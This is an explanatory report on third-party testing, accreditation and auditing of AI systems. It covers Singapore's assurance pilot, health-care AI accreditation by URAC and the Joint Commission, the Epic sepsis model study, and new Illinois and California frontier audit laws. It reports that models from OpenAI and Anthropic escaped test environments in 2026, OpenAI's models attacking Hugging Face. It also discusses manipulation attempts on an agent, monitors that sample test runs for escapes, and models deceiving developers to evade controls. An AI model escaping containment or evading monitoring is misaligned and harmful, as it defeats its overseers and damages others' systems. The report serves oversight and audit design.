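The pilot's organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. Models have improved a great deal since May 2025 and are probably better judges now, but a tester still needs to check how good a particular judge is before relying on its figures.

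There seems to be no public figure for what a company would pay for such a test, which a small business would need to know. The foundation's page on its AI Assurance Roundtable reports more than 100 participants and "hundreds of hours" of work. If that means fewer than 1,000 hours in total, the average was less than 60 hours per application.

The pilot showed that outside firms could test working applications in many industries within about four months. Because it matched each organisation with a tester, it could not show whether two firms would reach the same result on the same application. The organisers could find out fairly cheaply by having two firms test each of a few applications, without letting either see the other's work.

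Singapore drew on the pilot participants' experience for a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing generative AI applications, which it opened for comment in May 2025, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. On 7 July 2025 it turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), the sandbox still connects organisations with testers, and is meant to inform emerging standards and support a market for testing. The pilot's organisers had also hoped to prepare for eventually accrediting testers.

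Singapore's pilot took the practice-first approach in a relatively open form. Other testers can read the 17 case studies and criticise the methods, but the participants did not receive a certificate for their applications. AIUC started with requirements and a certificate, and most of what its testers learn about particular agents stays with AIUC and its clients.

### Why a test result expires

Both schemes test an application as it stands on a particular day. Suppose testers make 5,000 attempts to manipulate the shop's refund agent and none succeeds. If the attempts resemble those the agent will meet in use, its true failure rate is probably below 0.06%. That could still mean up to 60 failures in 100,000 attempts, but it is useful information. It stops being reliable once the shop changes any of several things:

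- **The model.** A newer model may be better on average but read the same instructions differently. A warning that stopped the old model from revealing addresses may not stop the new one.
- **The prompt.** If the shop adds an instruction to keep customers happy, the agent may become more generous with refunds.
- **A connected tool.** An agent that can only look up orders can be tricked into saying something foolish. If the shop lets it issue refunds, the same trick costs money, even though the model and its error rate have not changed.
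- **The setting.** Tests in English may not predict how the agent behaves in Malay.

AIUC's filing lists ten groups of changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent. One group includes new kinds of attack, which can make an old result obsolete even when the agent has not changed. AIUC prefers retesting only the affected parts, provided the bank can show that the rest is unaffected. That is often possible with ordinary software but harder with an agent, because the same model handles every request, and a new sentence about refunds might alter how it treats addresses. It is safer to rerun all the automated tests after every change and have people investigate any result that differs.

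AIUC-1 requires less than this. A company decides which changes need formal approval and tests those changes internally before release. Outside testers return at least every three months. If the company releases a new version every two weeks, they may test only one version in about six.

Model changes, major prompt changes and the removal of safeguards should all need approval. For other changes, AIUC-1 gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example of one large enough to need it. Under that rule, five successive drops of 5% would lower performance by 23%, yet none would need approval unless the company also compared each version with the one the outsiders had tested.

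The company may not know about a change, because many agents run on a model that another firm hosts and can update. The company therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version or promises notice of updates. AIUC recommends that banks record which configuration an assessor tested, when, and what would require a new test. If certificates included the same details, a buyer could compare them with the agent on sale.

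## Accrediting health care organisations that build or use AI

In US health care, accreditation usually applies to the organisation rather than to a certifier. A private body reviews and approves a hospital, pharmacy, insurer or vendor, and others rely on that approval. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts accreditation by the Joint Commission, a large hospital accreditor, as evidence that a hospital meets most of its conditions for payment. Insurers may require accreditation before admitting a provider to their networks. State laws also refer to accreditation, as Griffin (2026) told a meeting of state insurance legislators in *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation*.

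Since 2025, accreditors have extended this system to AI. They review how an organisation chooses, tests and supervises its AI, but they do not test the AI themselves. No payer or regulator appears to require this approval yet, so organisations seek it mainly to reassure customers and patients.

### URAC's tracks for developers and users

URAC, a non-profit accreditor founded in 1990, opened its AI programme in September 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI* quotes URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin, as saying that URAC had seen no need for one while President Biden's executive order on safe AI was in force. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, and Griffin wondered who was now looking out for patients.

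| Applicant | Main subjects of the standards |
|---|---|
| All applicants | Legal compliance, contracts, privacy, risk and impact analyses, staff training, and clinical, technical and ethical leadership |
| Developers | How they build and train a system, test it before release, deal with drift (performance that changes over time) and tell customers about its intended use and limits |
| Users, such as hospitals and pharmacies | How they test and monitor a system in their own setting, check that it suits their patients, train staff and disclose that they use it |

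An organisation that does both can apply on both tracks.

The requirement for users to test AI in their own setting matters most to patients. A hospital must describe how it will test, but the published outline of the standards contains no minimum accuracy. Griffin told Fierce Healthcare that URAC would not expect a community clinic and a large academic hospital to have identical procedures. "Tell us what your plan is," he said. This flexibility makes the programme practical for small organisations, but it also lets each applicant set its own limit on errors, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

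### How URAC reviews an applicant

The applicant uploads its policies, reports and other documents, marking the passage that meets each requirement. A reviewer scores a document without a marked passage as "Not Met", according to URAC's *We are here to guide you every step of the way*. The reviewer can make up to two rounds of requests for more information. In the validation review that follows, reviewers meet staff and check files, in person or online, to see whether daily practice matches the policies. The reviewer then sends a report without the applicant's name to a committee, which makes the accreditation decision.

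Concealing the applicant's name from the committee protects against favouritism towards a famous hospital or a large client. But the committee relies on a summary by a reviewer who scores the first documents, helps the applicant improve by discussing "specific recommendations" and conducts the validation review. URAC calls this an educational approach and says it does no consulting. The draft rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid such recommendations.

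URAC usually takes four to five months to decide on an application, and accreditation lasts three years, according to its *Everything you need to know to help with your accreditation process*. URAC's reviewers are nurses and pharmacists, who are well placed to notice that an alert reaches the wrong person on a ward, but judging whether a developer's validation study was sound requires a different skill.

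Midway through the three years, URAC picks some organisations at random for another check, usually online and with advance notice. All accredited organisations must also report material changes within 30 days. URAC's examples include a new owner, a new address and a government investigation, but not a new AI model, which could affect patients much more than a new address would.

URAC's marketing claims more than its review can establish. *Health Care AI*, a URAC page for developers, invites them to position their product as "the gold standard for safety, equity, and compliance". A notice at the bottom of the page states that accreditation "does not certify legal/regulatory compliance or AI system safety/effectiveness". The notice is accurate, but a hospital that sees URAC's seal on a vendor's website may never read it.

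### What the first accredited companies changed

URAC announced its first three AI accreditations in August 2026 and had eight by 4 September. The eight accredited organisations work in fields such as pharmacy, online mental health care and medical review, and none appears to be a hospital.

RediMinds, a technology and consulting firm, was among the first three. Its founder, Madhu Reddiboina, said in URAC's (2026) announcement that the review had led the company to examine how people used AI day to day. RediMinds strengthened its training on "shadow AI" (AI tools that employees use without approval), clarified what information employees may enter into public AI tools, and disclosed its use of AI at more points in its work. An executive at SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy, said the review had led the pharmacy to strengthen how it evaluates and monitors AI.

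Both companies have an interest in praising an accreditation they paid for and now advertise, and URAC chose the quotations. Reddiboina's account is still believable because the changes are specific and modest. Training may prevent employees from pasting patients' records into public chatbots, which can do real harm. But neither company reported that its AI had become more accurate, or that the review had led it to reject a tool.

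### The Joint Commission's certification

In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and professional societies. The two organisations planned guidance, "playbooks" and a certification, and hoped to reach more than 80% of US health care organisations.

The guidance followed in September. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* summarises its seven elements, which include governance, patient privacy, data security, continuing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety problems. According to 24x7's *Joint Commission, CHAI Release Initial Guidance AI Healthcare*, the guidance also calls for policies on validating AI locally, but its recommendations are high-level so that organisations at any stage of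 adoption can use them.

The Joint Commission launched the voluntary certification on 1 June 2026 (2 Minute Medicine, *Hospitals face a new test of artificial intelligence governance*). It is open to hospitals and health systems that can show effective data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring, and staff training. *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports from an interview with the Joint Commission's leaders that each organisation decides which of its AI tools must go through its governance process.

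Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey health system, was the first to earn the certification (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). Its medical informatics chief said the system had been refining its AI governance for years. The first certificate therefore went to an organisation that probably needed it least, so it is weak evidence of how much certification would change an average hospital. There seems to be no public count of later certificates.

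On 2 December 2026 the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). The programme will start with ten pilot sites in 2027.

### The plan for assurance laboratories

CHAI had originally wanted to test the AI itself. In a December 2023 article in the medical journal JAMA, its leaders proposed a national network of assurance laboratories. These independent laboratories would test developers' clinical models against agreed standards before hospitals bought them. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, envisaged about 30 laboratories, spread across the country so that their data reflected the national population.

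Supporters of assurance laboratories argued that hospitals had unequal means to test AI, so patients at poorer ones would bear more of the risk. The laboratories would be a "shared resource", as *Assurance labs urgently needed as healthcare AI expands* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported, so 100 hospitals considering the same model would not each have to start from scratch.

The Fierce Healthcare article *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that in October 2024 about 80 people from member organisations were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

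The plan collapsed in early 2025. Anderson said hospitals cared more about monitoring AI after they had installed it. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI began to recommend companies that help hospitals manage their AI, which it at first called "assurance resource providers". According to Signal1, one of these companies, CHAI asked them in February 2026 to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI.

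One of these partnerships does resemble a laboratory. Two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai and Morehouse, supplied patient data to the company BeeKeeper AI, which can run different vendors' heart failure models on the data in a secure environment. This may partly explain why *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*, published in Becker's Hospital Review in late 2025, credited CHAI with two assurance laboratories. Fierce Healthcare's account is more detailed and includes Anderson's admission that the original concept was a misstep.

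The plan changed for a practical reason. Signal1's co-founder described health systems going from 50 AI tools to 100 and then 300, more than any laboratory could retest after every update. But helping a hospital supervise its tools does not provide an independent test of any of them.

### Objections about conflicts of interest and market power

Some of CHAI's critics objected mainly to who would control the testing. CHAI's leaders included people from Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, which develop or invest in medical AI. The venture capital firm a16z and others feared that large companies would use the testing laboratories to decide which competitors could enter the market. Republican members of Congress worried about the possibility of fee-based laboratories "comprised of companies that compete", according to Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*.

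Two federal health officials were also non-voting members of CHAI's board. In a letter published by the Justice Department, the AI Healthcare Working Group (2024) called this a clear conflict of interest. Both officials left the board in July 2024.

Anderson replied that the smaller firms should join. He told Reader (2024), a Politico journalist, that CHAI would be a failure if it consisted only of academic institutions and big technology companies. CHAI also promised membership fees on a sliding scale. Wider membership would have given start-ups a say in the standards, but it would not have made a laboratory neutral when testing products from its owner's rivals. The academic hospitals likely to host the laboratories would also have had access to other developers' intellectual property.

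In October 2025 Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, then the deputy health secretary and the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attacked CHAI in a *Washington Examiner* article, "Harnessing AI to make America healthy again". They wrote that the Biden administration had given CHAI the power to regulate start-ups, which they called "regulatory outsourcing". This was an exaggeration, since the national network never opened and O'Neill himself told Politico that CHAI had no regulatory authority. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after the article was published.

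The critics had interests too, as a16z invests in start-ups that would have faced the tests. But their point about ownership is sound, and it would apply to any laboratory run by a company that sells AI. It is a reason to separate testers from developers, as accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 tries to do, but not to do without testers. The American Heart Association and the company Dandelion Health are now developing a smaller laboratory for AI that predicts heart disease.

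### A sepsis model at a new hospital

A well-known study of a sepsis model shows what a review of an organisation can miss. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, used data from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems to build a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

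*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with what later happened to patients in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

The researchers measured how often the model scored a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the model achieved 63% in Michigan. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed two-thirds of all sepsis cases.

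Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, which Epic said users should do before relying on it. The two sides had also defined sepsis differently, which may explain some of the gap. But Epic's objection implies that a hospital could not use the company's figures to predict how the model would perform there without local work.

These results concern the model's first version. Epic later released a second and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. Another study at Michigan, published in 2024, found that the first version did little better than chance when researchers counted only the scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

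Even if a model's error rates stay the same, it can be less useful at a hospital where fewer patients have the condition it detects. In Michigan, the sepsis model detected 33% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flagged about 17% of the others. If only 2% of another hospital's patients developed sepsis, the share of correct alerts would be (0.33 × 0.02)/(0.33 × 0.02 + 0.17 × 0.98), or about 4%, and nurses would answer about 25 alerts for each patient with sepsis they found.

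A hospital could have a responsible committee, trained staff and a careful purchasing policy, and still not know how accurate an AI tool's scores were for its own patients until it compared them with those patients' records. URAC's standards do ask users to test in their own setting, so a good reviewer might discover that a hospital had never done so. To make that more likely, accreditors could pick a few of an applicant's AI tools and ask for the local test results, the performance threshold the hospital had set beforehand and what it did if a tool missed it.

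Small hospitals would struggle to produce those results. A hospital needs about 85 patients with sepsis to estimate the share of cases that a model catches to within ten percentage points, if the true share is near Michigan's 33%. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, that takes about 1,200 stays, which a large hospital has within weeks. A rural hospital with 20 cases a year would need more than four years, and its supplier might well have replaced the model by then. It would have to pool its records with those of similar hospitals or rely on a shared laboratory whose data included patients like its own.

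## Audits of frontier AI developers written into law before audit standards

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments. These escapes are a simple argument for auditing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic overlooked its first three cases for months, and an outsider with access to its records might have found them sooner.

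State legislators had started work before the incidents became public. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes what Illinois, California and Virginia enacted in 2026. The article is by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the new laws. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California will keep a register of AI auditors and set criteria for "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that the state approves to assess AI. Virginia ordered a study. All three states acted before there was an agreed standard for auditing frontier developers.

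### Who must have an audit in Illinois, and what the auditor checks

The Illinois bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in early July. California and New York already had laws requiring large developers to publish safety information, but Illinois was the first state to add a compulsory audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

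The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue would not need an audit, however capable its model, but would still have to publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents.

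From 1 January 2028 a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
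- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and responds to incidents. It must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The internal-use requirement comes closest to what happened in 2026.

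Once a year, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires the developer to follow its framework, publish a report on each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also bars misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The protections for whistleblowers and the duty to report incidents within 72 hours are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them, except where the developer's framework makes promises about the same things. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) therefore describes the audit too broadly, as covering the Act's requirements in general.

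The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods and the information reviewed. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have standards for planning an audit, collecting evidence and reporting on it, but those standards do not include a way to tell whether a safeguard would stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen.

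### Following a framework and having an adequate one

An auditor can confirm that a developer fully followed its framework without assessing whether the framework is any good. For example, a developer might promise to review a random 1% of its internal test runs for signs that a model has escaped. If the year's reviews are complete, the auditor can report that the developer complied without considering whether 1% is enough to detect an escape.

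Suppose that three escapes are hidden among 141,000 test runs, roughly the number that Anthropic reviewed after OpenAI's disclosure. A random 1% sample has only about a 3% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.99³). To have a 90% chance of including at least one, the developer would have to review more than half of all its runs. An auditor could do this calculation in an hour, and it may well be the most useful part of the audit, but the law requires the auditor to check only whether the developer did what it had promised.

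The law requires the developer itself to review, before releasing a model, whether its safeguards are adequate. The developer must also describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. If it commits to outside testing there, the auditor can check that the testing took place. Latham & Watkins call the equivalent clauses in California and New York "a self-described policy commitment", and that description also fits this law's clause.

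The penalties may also encourage developers to promise less. The state can fine a developer for breaking its framework, but apparently not for writing a weak one. A developer that promises to review every test run therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises to review "an appropriate sample". A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Public criticism may discourage developers from weakening their frameworks, though vague wording attracts less attention than a broken promise.

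There is still a good case for starting with compliance. For years, developers have made safety promises that outsiders could not check. An auditor can establish that a company skipped a promised test without having to decide how much risk society should accept. If the law had also required auditors to judge whether a framework was adequate, with no standard to apply, each audit firm would have decided privately how much risk was acceptable, for a paying client. Legislators or a regulator would be better placed to make that decision, but the Act does not appear to give any state body the power to reject a framework.

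### Access, publication and penalties

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The New York City auditors who struggled to get data from employers had no such right. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The text mentions only "materials" and does not say whether an auditor may run its own tests on a model, which could matter a great deal if the auditor and developer disagree about what is necessary.

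Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The law guarantees state officials access only to a redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some.

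Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties in court. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer might therefore worry more about an embarrassing audit report than about the fine, which makes the redactions more important.

Incident reports may not reveal problems that arise between audits. Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's systems during a test and hurt nobody, its developer would probably have to report it only if the model had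 deceived the developer in this way.

### California's approved verifiers

California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, changed greatly in the legislature, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Under an early version, private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

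A later version would have created a state commission to write audit standards. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have set minimum standards for complying with California law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded what the law required. Legislators then dropped the commission and its standards too.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency a smaller job. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for deciding which auditors qualify as independent verification organisations. It must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also consider each applicant's technical staff, risk assessment methods and independence from the companies the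 applicant assesses.

Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency decides whether the applicant is competent to use them, but the law does not require it to choose a single method for all applicants, so two approved verifiers could test the same model differently and reach different conclusions. Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its standards and methods. If those summaries are detailed enough, a later committee could compare them and write a common standard.

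SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers may want an audit for that reason alone. But they no longer get the legal presumption, which would have made a verifier's certificate valuable to them even if the verifier's tests were poor.

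### California's auditor registry

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The definition is not limited to frontier models. California's frontier AI law does not require an audit, so at first the registry will affect frontier developers mainly when they choose to buy one.

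To register, an auditor pays a fee and provides its contact details, any certifications, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The state publishes this information, though auditors may redact trade secrets. The law does not require an examination or an official check of competence before registration, although the Transparency Coalition describes the scheme as licensing. An auditor must assign people who together have the necessary skills, and the state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

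A registered auditor must use widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where none are available, it can use its own method. The auditor must give the client a report on the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any important gaps in the auditor's access. This requirement would have improved many of the New York audits, but the law does not require anyone to publish the report.

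California's rules on independence are more detailed than those in Illinois.

| | Illinois, audits from 2028 | California AB 1405, audits from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer | Usually the company being audited |
| Financial interest in the client | Forbidden | Forbidden if it could reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Fee that depends on the result | Forbidden | No specific rule |
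| Auditing one's own earlier work | No specific rule | Forbidden |
| Client's former employees on the audit team | No specific rule | Forbidden for 12 months if they had an important role in the matter being audited |
| Taking a job with the client | No specific rule | Individual auditors may not seek or accept one during the audit |

The last rule is weaker than legislators first proposed. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets auditors seek a job with the client within days of signing a favourable report.

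Licensed accountants are exempt from these independence rules if they follow their profession's own, written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The institute's rules are older and better tested, and they forbid some things that AB 1405 does not mention. But they were written for accountants' work, and following them does not make someone a good judge of a cyberattack test.

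### The objection that a registry came too early

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that there were no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging the quality of AI auditors. She argued that a registry without them "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality and will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive, who testified in favour of the bill, said that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. He called the bill "a good first step".

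The comparison with accounting partly supports the Chamber. Investors can use audited accounts because companies calculate profit by broadly the same rules, and AI developers have no equivalent rules for calculating risk. But the history of accounting also partly supports acting early. In 1933, US law began to require audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public, and American accountants did not adopt general auditing standards until the late 1940s. Compulsory audits gave them a reason to agree on standards. However, they could build on a long tradition of bookkeeping, and everyone already measured the results in dollars.

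The Chamber also represents businesses that would have to pay for audits, and "premature" is an easy objection to any new rule. California's timetable partly addresses it, because the agency's criteria for verifiers are due a year before the registry opens. Auditors will also have to disclose which standards they use, so even if 30 auditors list 30 different methods, the state will at least know how large the problem is. The more serious danger is that customers will treat registration as a sign of quality. The law requires the registry to carry a prominent notice that it is not an endorsement, but URAC's accreditation of health care companies carries a similar notice that is easy to miss.

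Illinois's audits begin a year before California's registry opens, and Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the financial independence the law requires. The firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now. The first auditors will probably strongly influence what later counts as good practice.

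### Virginia and Congress

Virginia's HB 797 directed a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent verification organisations and to recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. If Virginia chooses licensing, it could require auditors to prove their competence before they start work, which California's registry does not require.

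A June discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only if the federal rules include independent audits that are at least as strict.

### The White House accord

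*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 on what the White House called "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants in the White House meeting. It describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

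At the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

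According to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article in Fortune, developers under the accord are to watch for risks, put controls in place and hire outsiders to check that the controls are effective. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the company's response. Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, or agree to a scope that left out the most serious risks.

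Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and has certified Anthropic's management of AI. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman is already accredited, so such rules would probably bring it business and keep out some competitors. She also praises combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, but doesn't mention in the article that Schellman audits for AIUC-1.

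Her objection is still sound. Illinois at least forbids financial interests and fees that depend on the result. The accord apparently forbids neither, so Illinois probably could not accept compliance with it in place of the state's own audit. A company that signs the accord can choose its assessor and decide what "independent" means, and nobody has promised to publish the assessor's findings.

### What auditors can conclude from the access they have

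A well-designed law also has to make auditors examine the right things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which sets out eight conditions for effective assessment, warns that a badly designed system could miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring software as one that appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

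The new state laws illustrate each of these dangers. In Illinois, a developer could leave a cause of risk out of its framework, and the auditor would have no commitment about it to check. The audit also covers only catastrophes, so it would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice unless the harm met the law's definition of a catastrophe. The legal presumption in the early version of SB 813 could have protected a developer from injured people's legal claims based on a poor test.

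Researchers at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, have proposed a way to show readers how deep an audit went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside testers do now. At each higher level, the auditor sees more of the company and relies less on its word. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

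A level of this kind describes how much an auditor could find out, so a developer could have a level 2 audit that found its safety work to be very poor. Levels would still help readers, who may now see the word "audit" applied both to a week of reading documents and to months of testing. The next table, which does not correspond exactly to AVERI's levels, shows what an auditor can conclude from different kinds of access.

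| What the auditor can use | What the evidence can support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The developer has a framework that covers the required subjects | Staff may not follow it |
| The released model, through the same interface as customers | The model and its safeguards behaved in a certain way in the tests | Other prompts may get round the safeguards, and internal models may behave differently |
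| Internal records and interviews | Staff followed the procedure in the cases the auditor checked | Records may be incomplete, or the procedure may be inadequate |
| The model without its safeguards, with time to adapt it | A better estimate of the harm the model could do if safeguards failed | The testers may lack the skill to bring out its full abilities |
| Continuous access, with independent ways to check the records | The developer is unlikely to have hidden a model, a test or a change | People may still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

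The Illinois audit mainly requires internal records. If an auditor picks 60 of a developer's safety approvals at random and finds that all 60 followed the framework, the developer could still have broken it in up to about 5% of all approvals (3 divided by 60, at 95% confidence), or 50 out of 1,000. This calculation assumes that the developer gave the auditor a complete list to choose from. An auditor who cannot check the list against computer logs has to trust that the company did not leave out approvals that broke the framework.

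Auditors who have access to the model face other difficulties. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that people disagree about the main risks and how they might arise. If testers spend two weeks trying to make a model help with a cyberattack and fail, the model may be safe, or the testers may have needed more time. An auditor should therefore report how hard the testers tried, how much computing power they used and whether they could retrain the model.

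More access also carries risks. An auditor with a copy of an unreleased model is another target for thieves, and an auditor who knows a developer's methods could reveal them to a competitor. Illinois's rules on reading documents at the developer's premises are a reasonable response to these risks, but they become a problem if they prevent the auditor from keeping enough evidence to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

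### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under all these arrangements, the company being audited can choose and pay its auditor. Fear of losing its reputation did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, though the Transparency Coalition cites Andersen's later collapse to argue that reputation keeps financial auditors honest. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and slightly more from selling it other services. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and creating a public board to inspect audit firms, neither of which the Illinois law does.

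The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a randomised experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required certain factories to have their pollution audited every year by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and randomly assigned 240 factories to keep this system for two years and 233 to use a new one.

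Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The engineers also took measurements at factories under the usual system, and found that 59% exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Auditors had reported that only 7% did, and suspiciously many of their readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a pollution limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the false reports were due to incentives rather than a lack of skill.

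Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. Honest audits can therefore improve companies' behavior, at least where a regulator is willing to act on the results.

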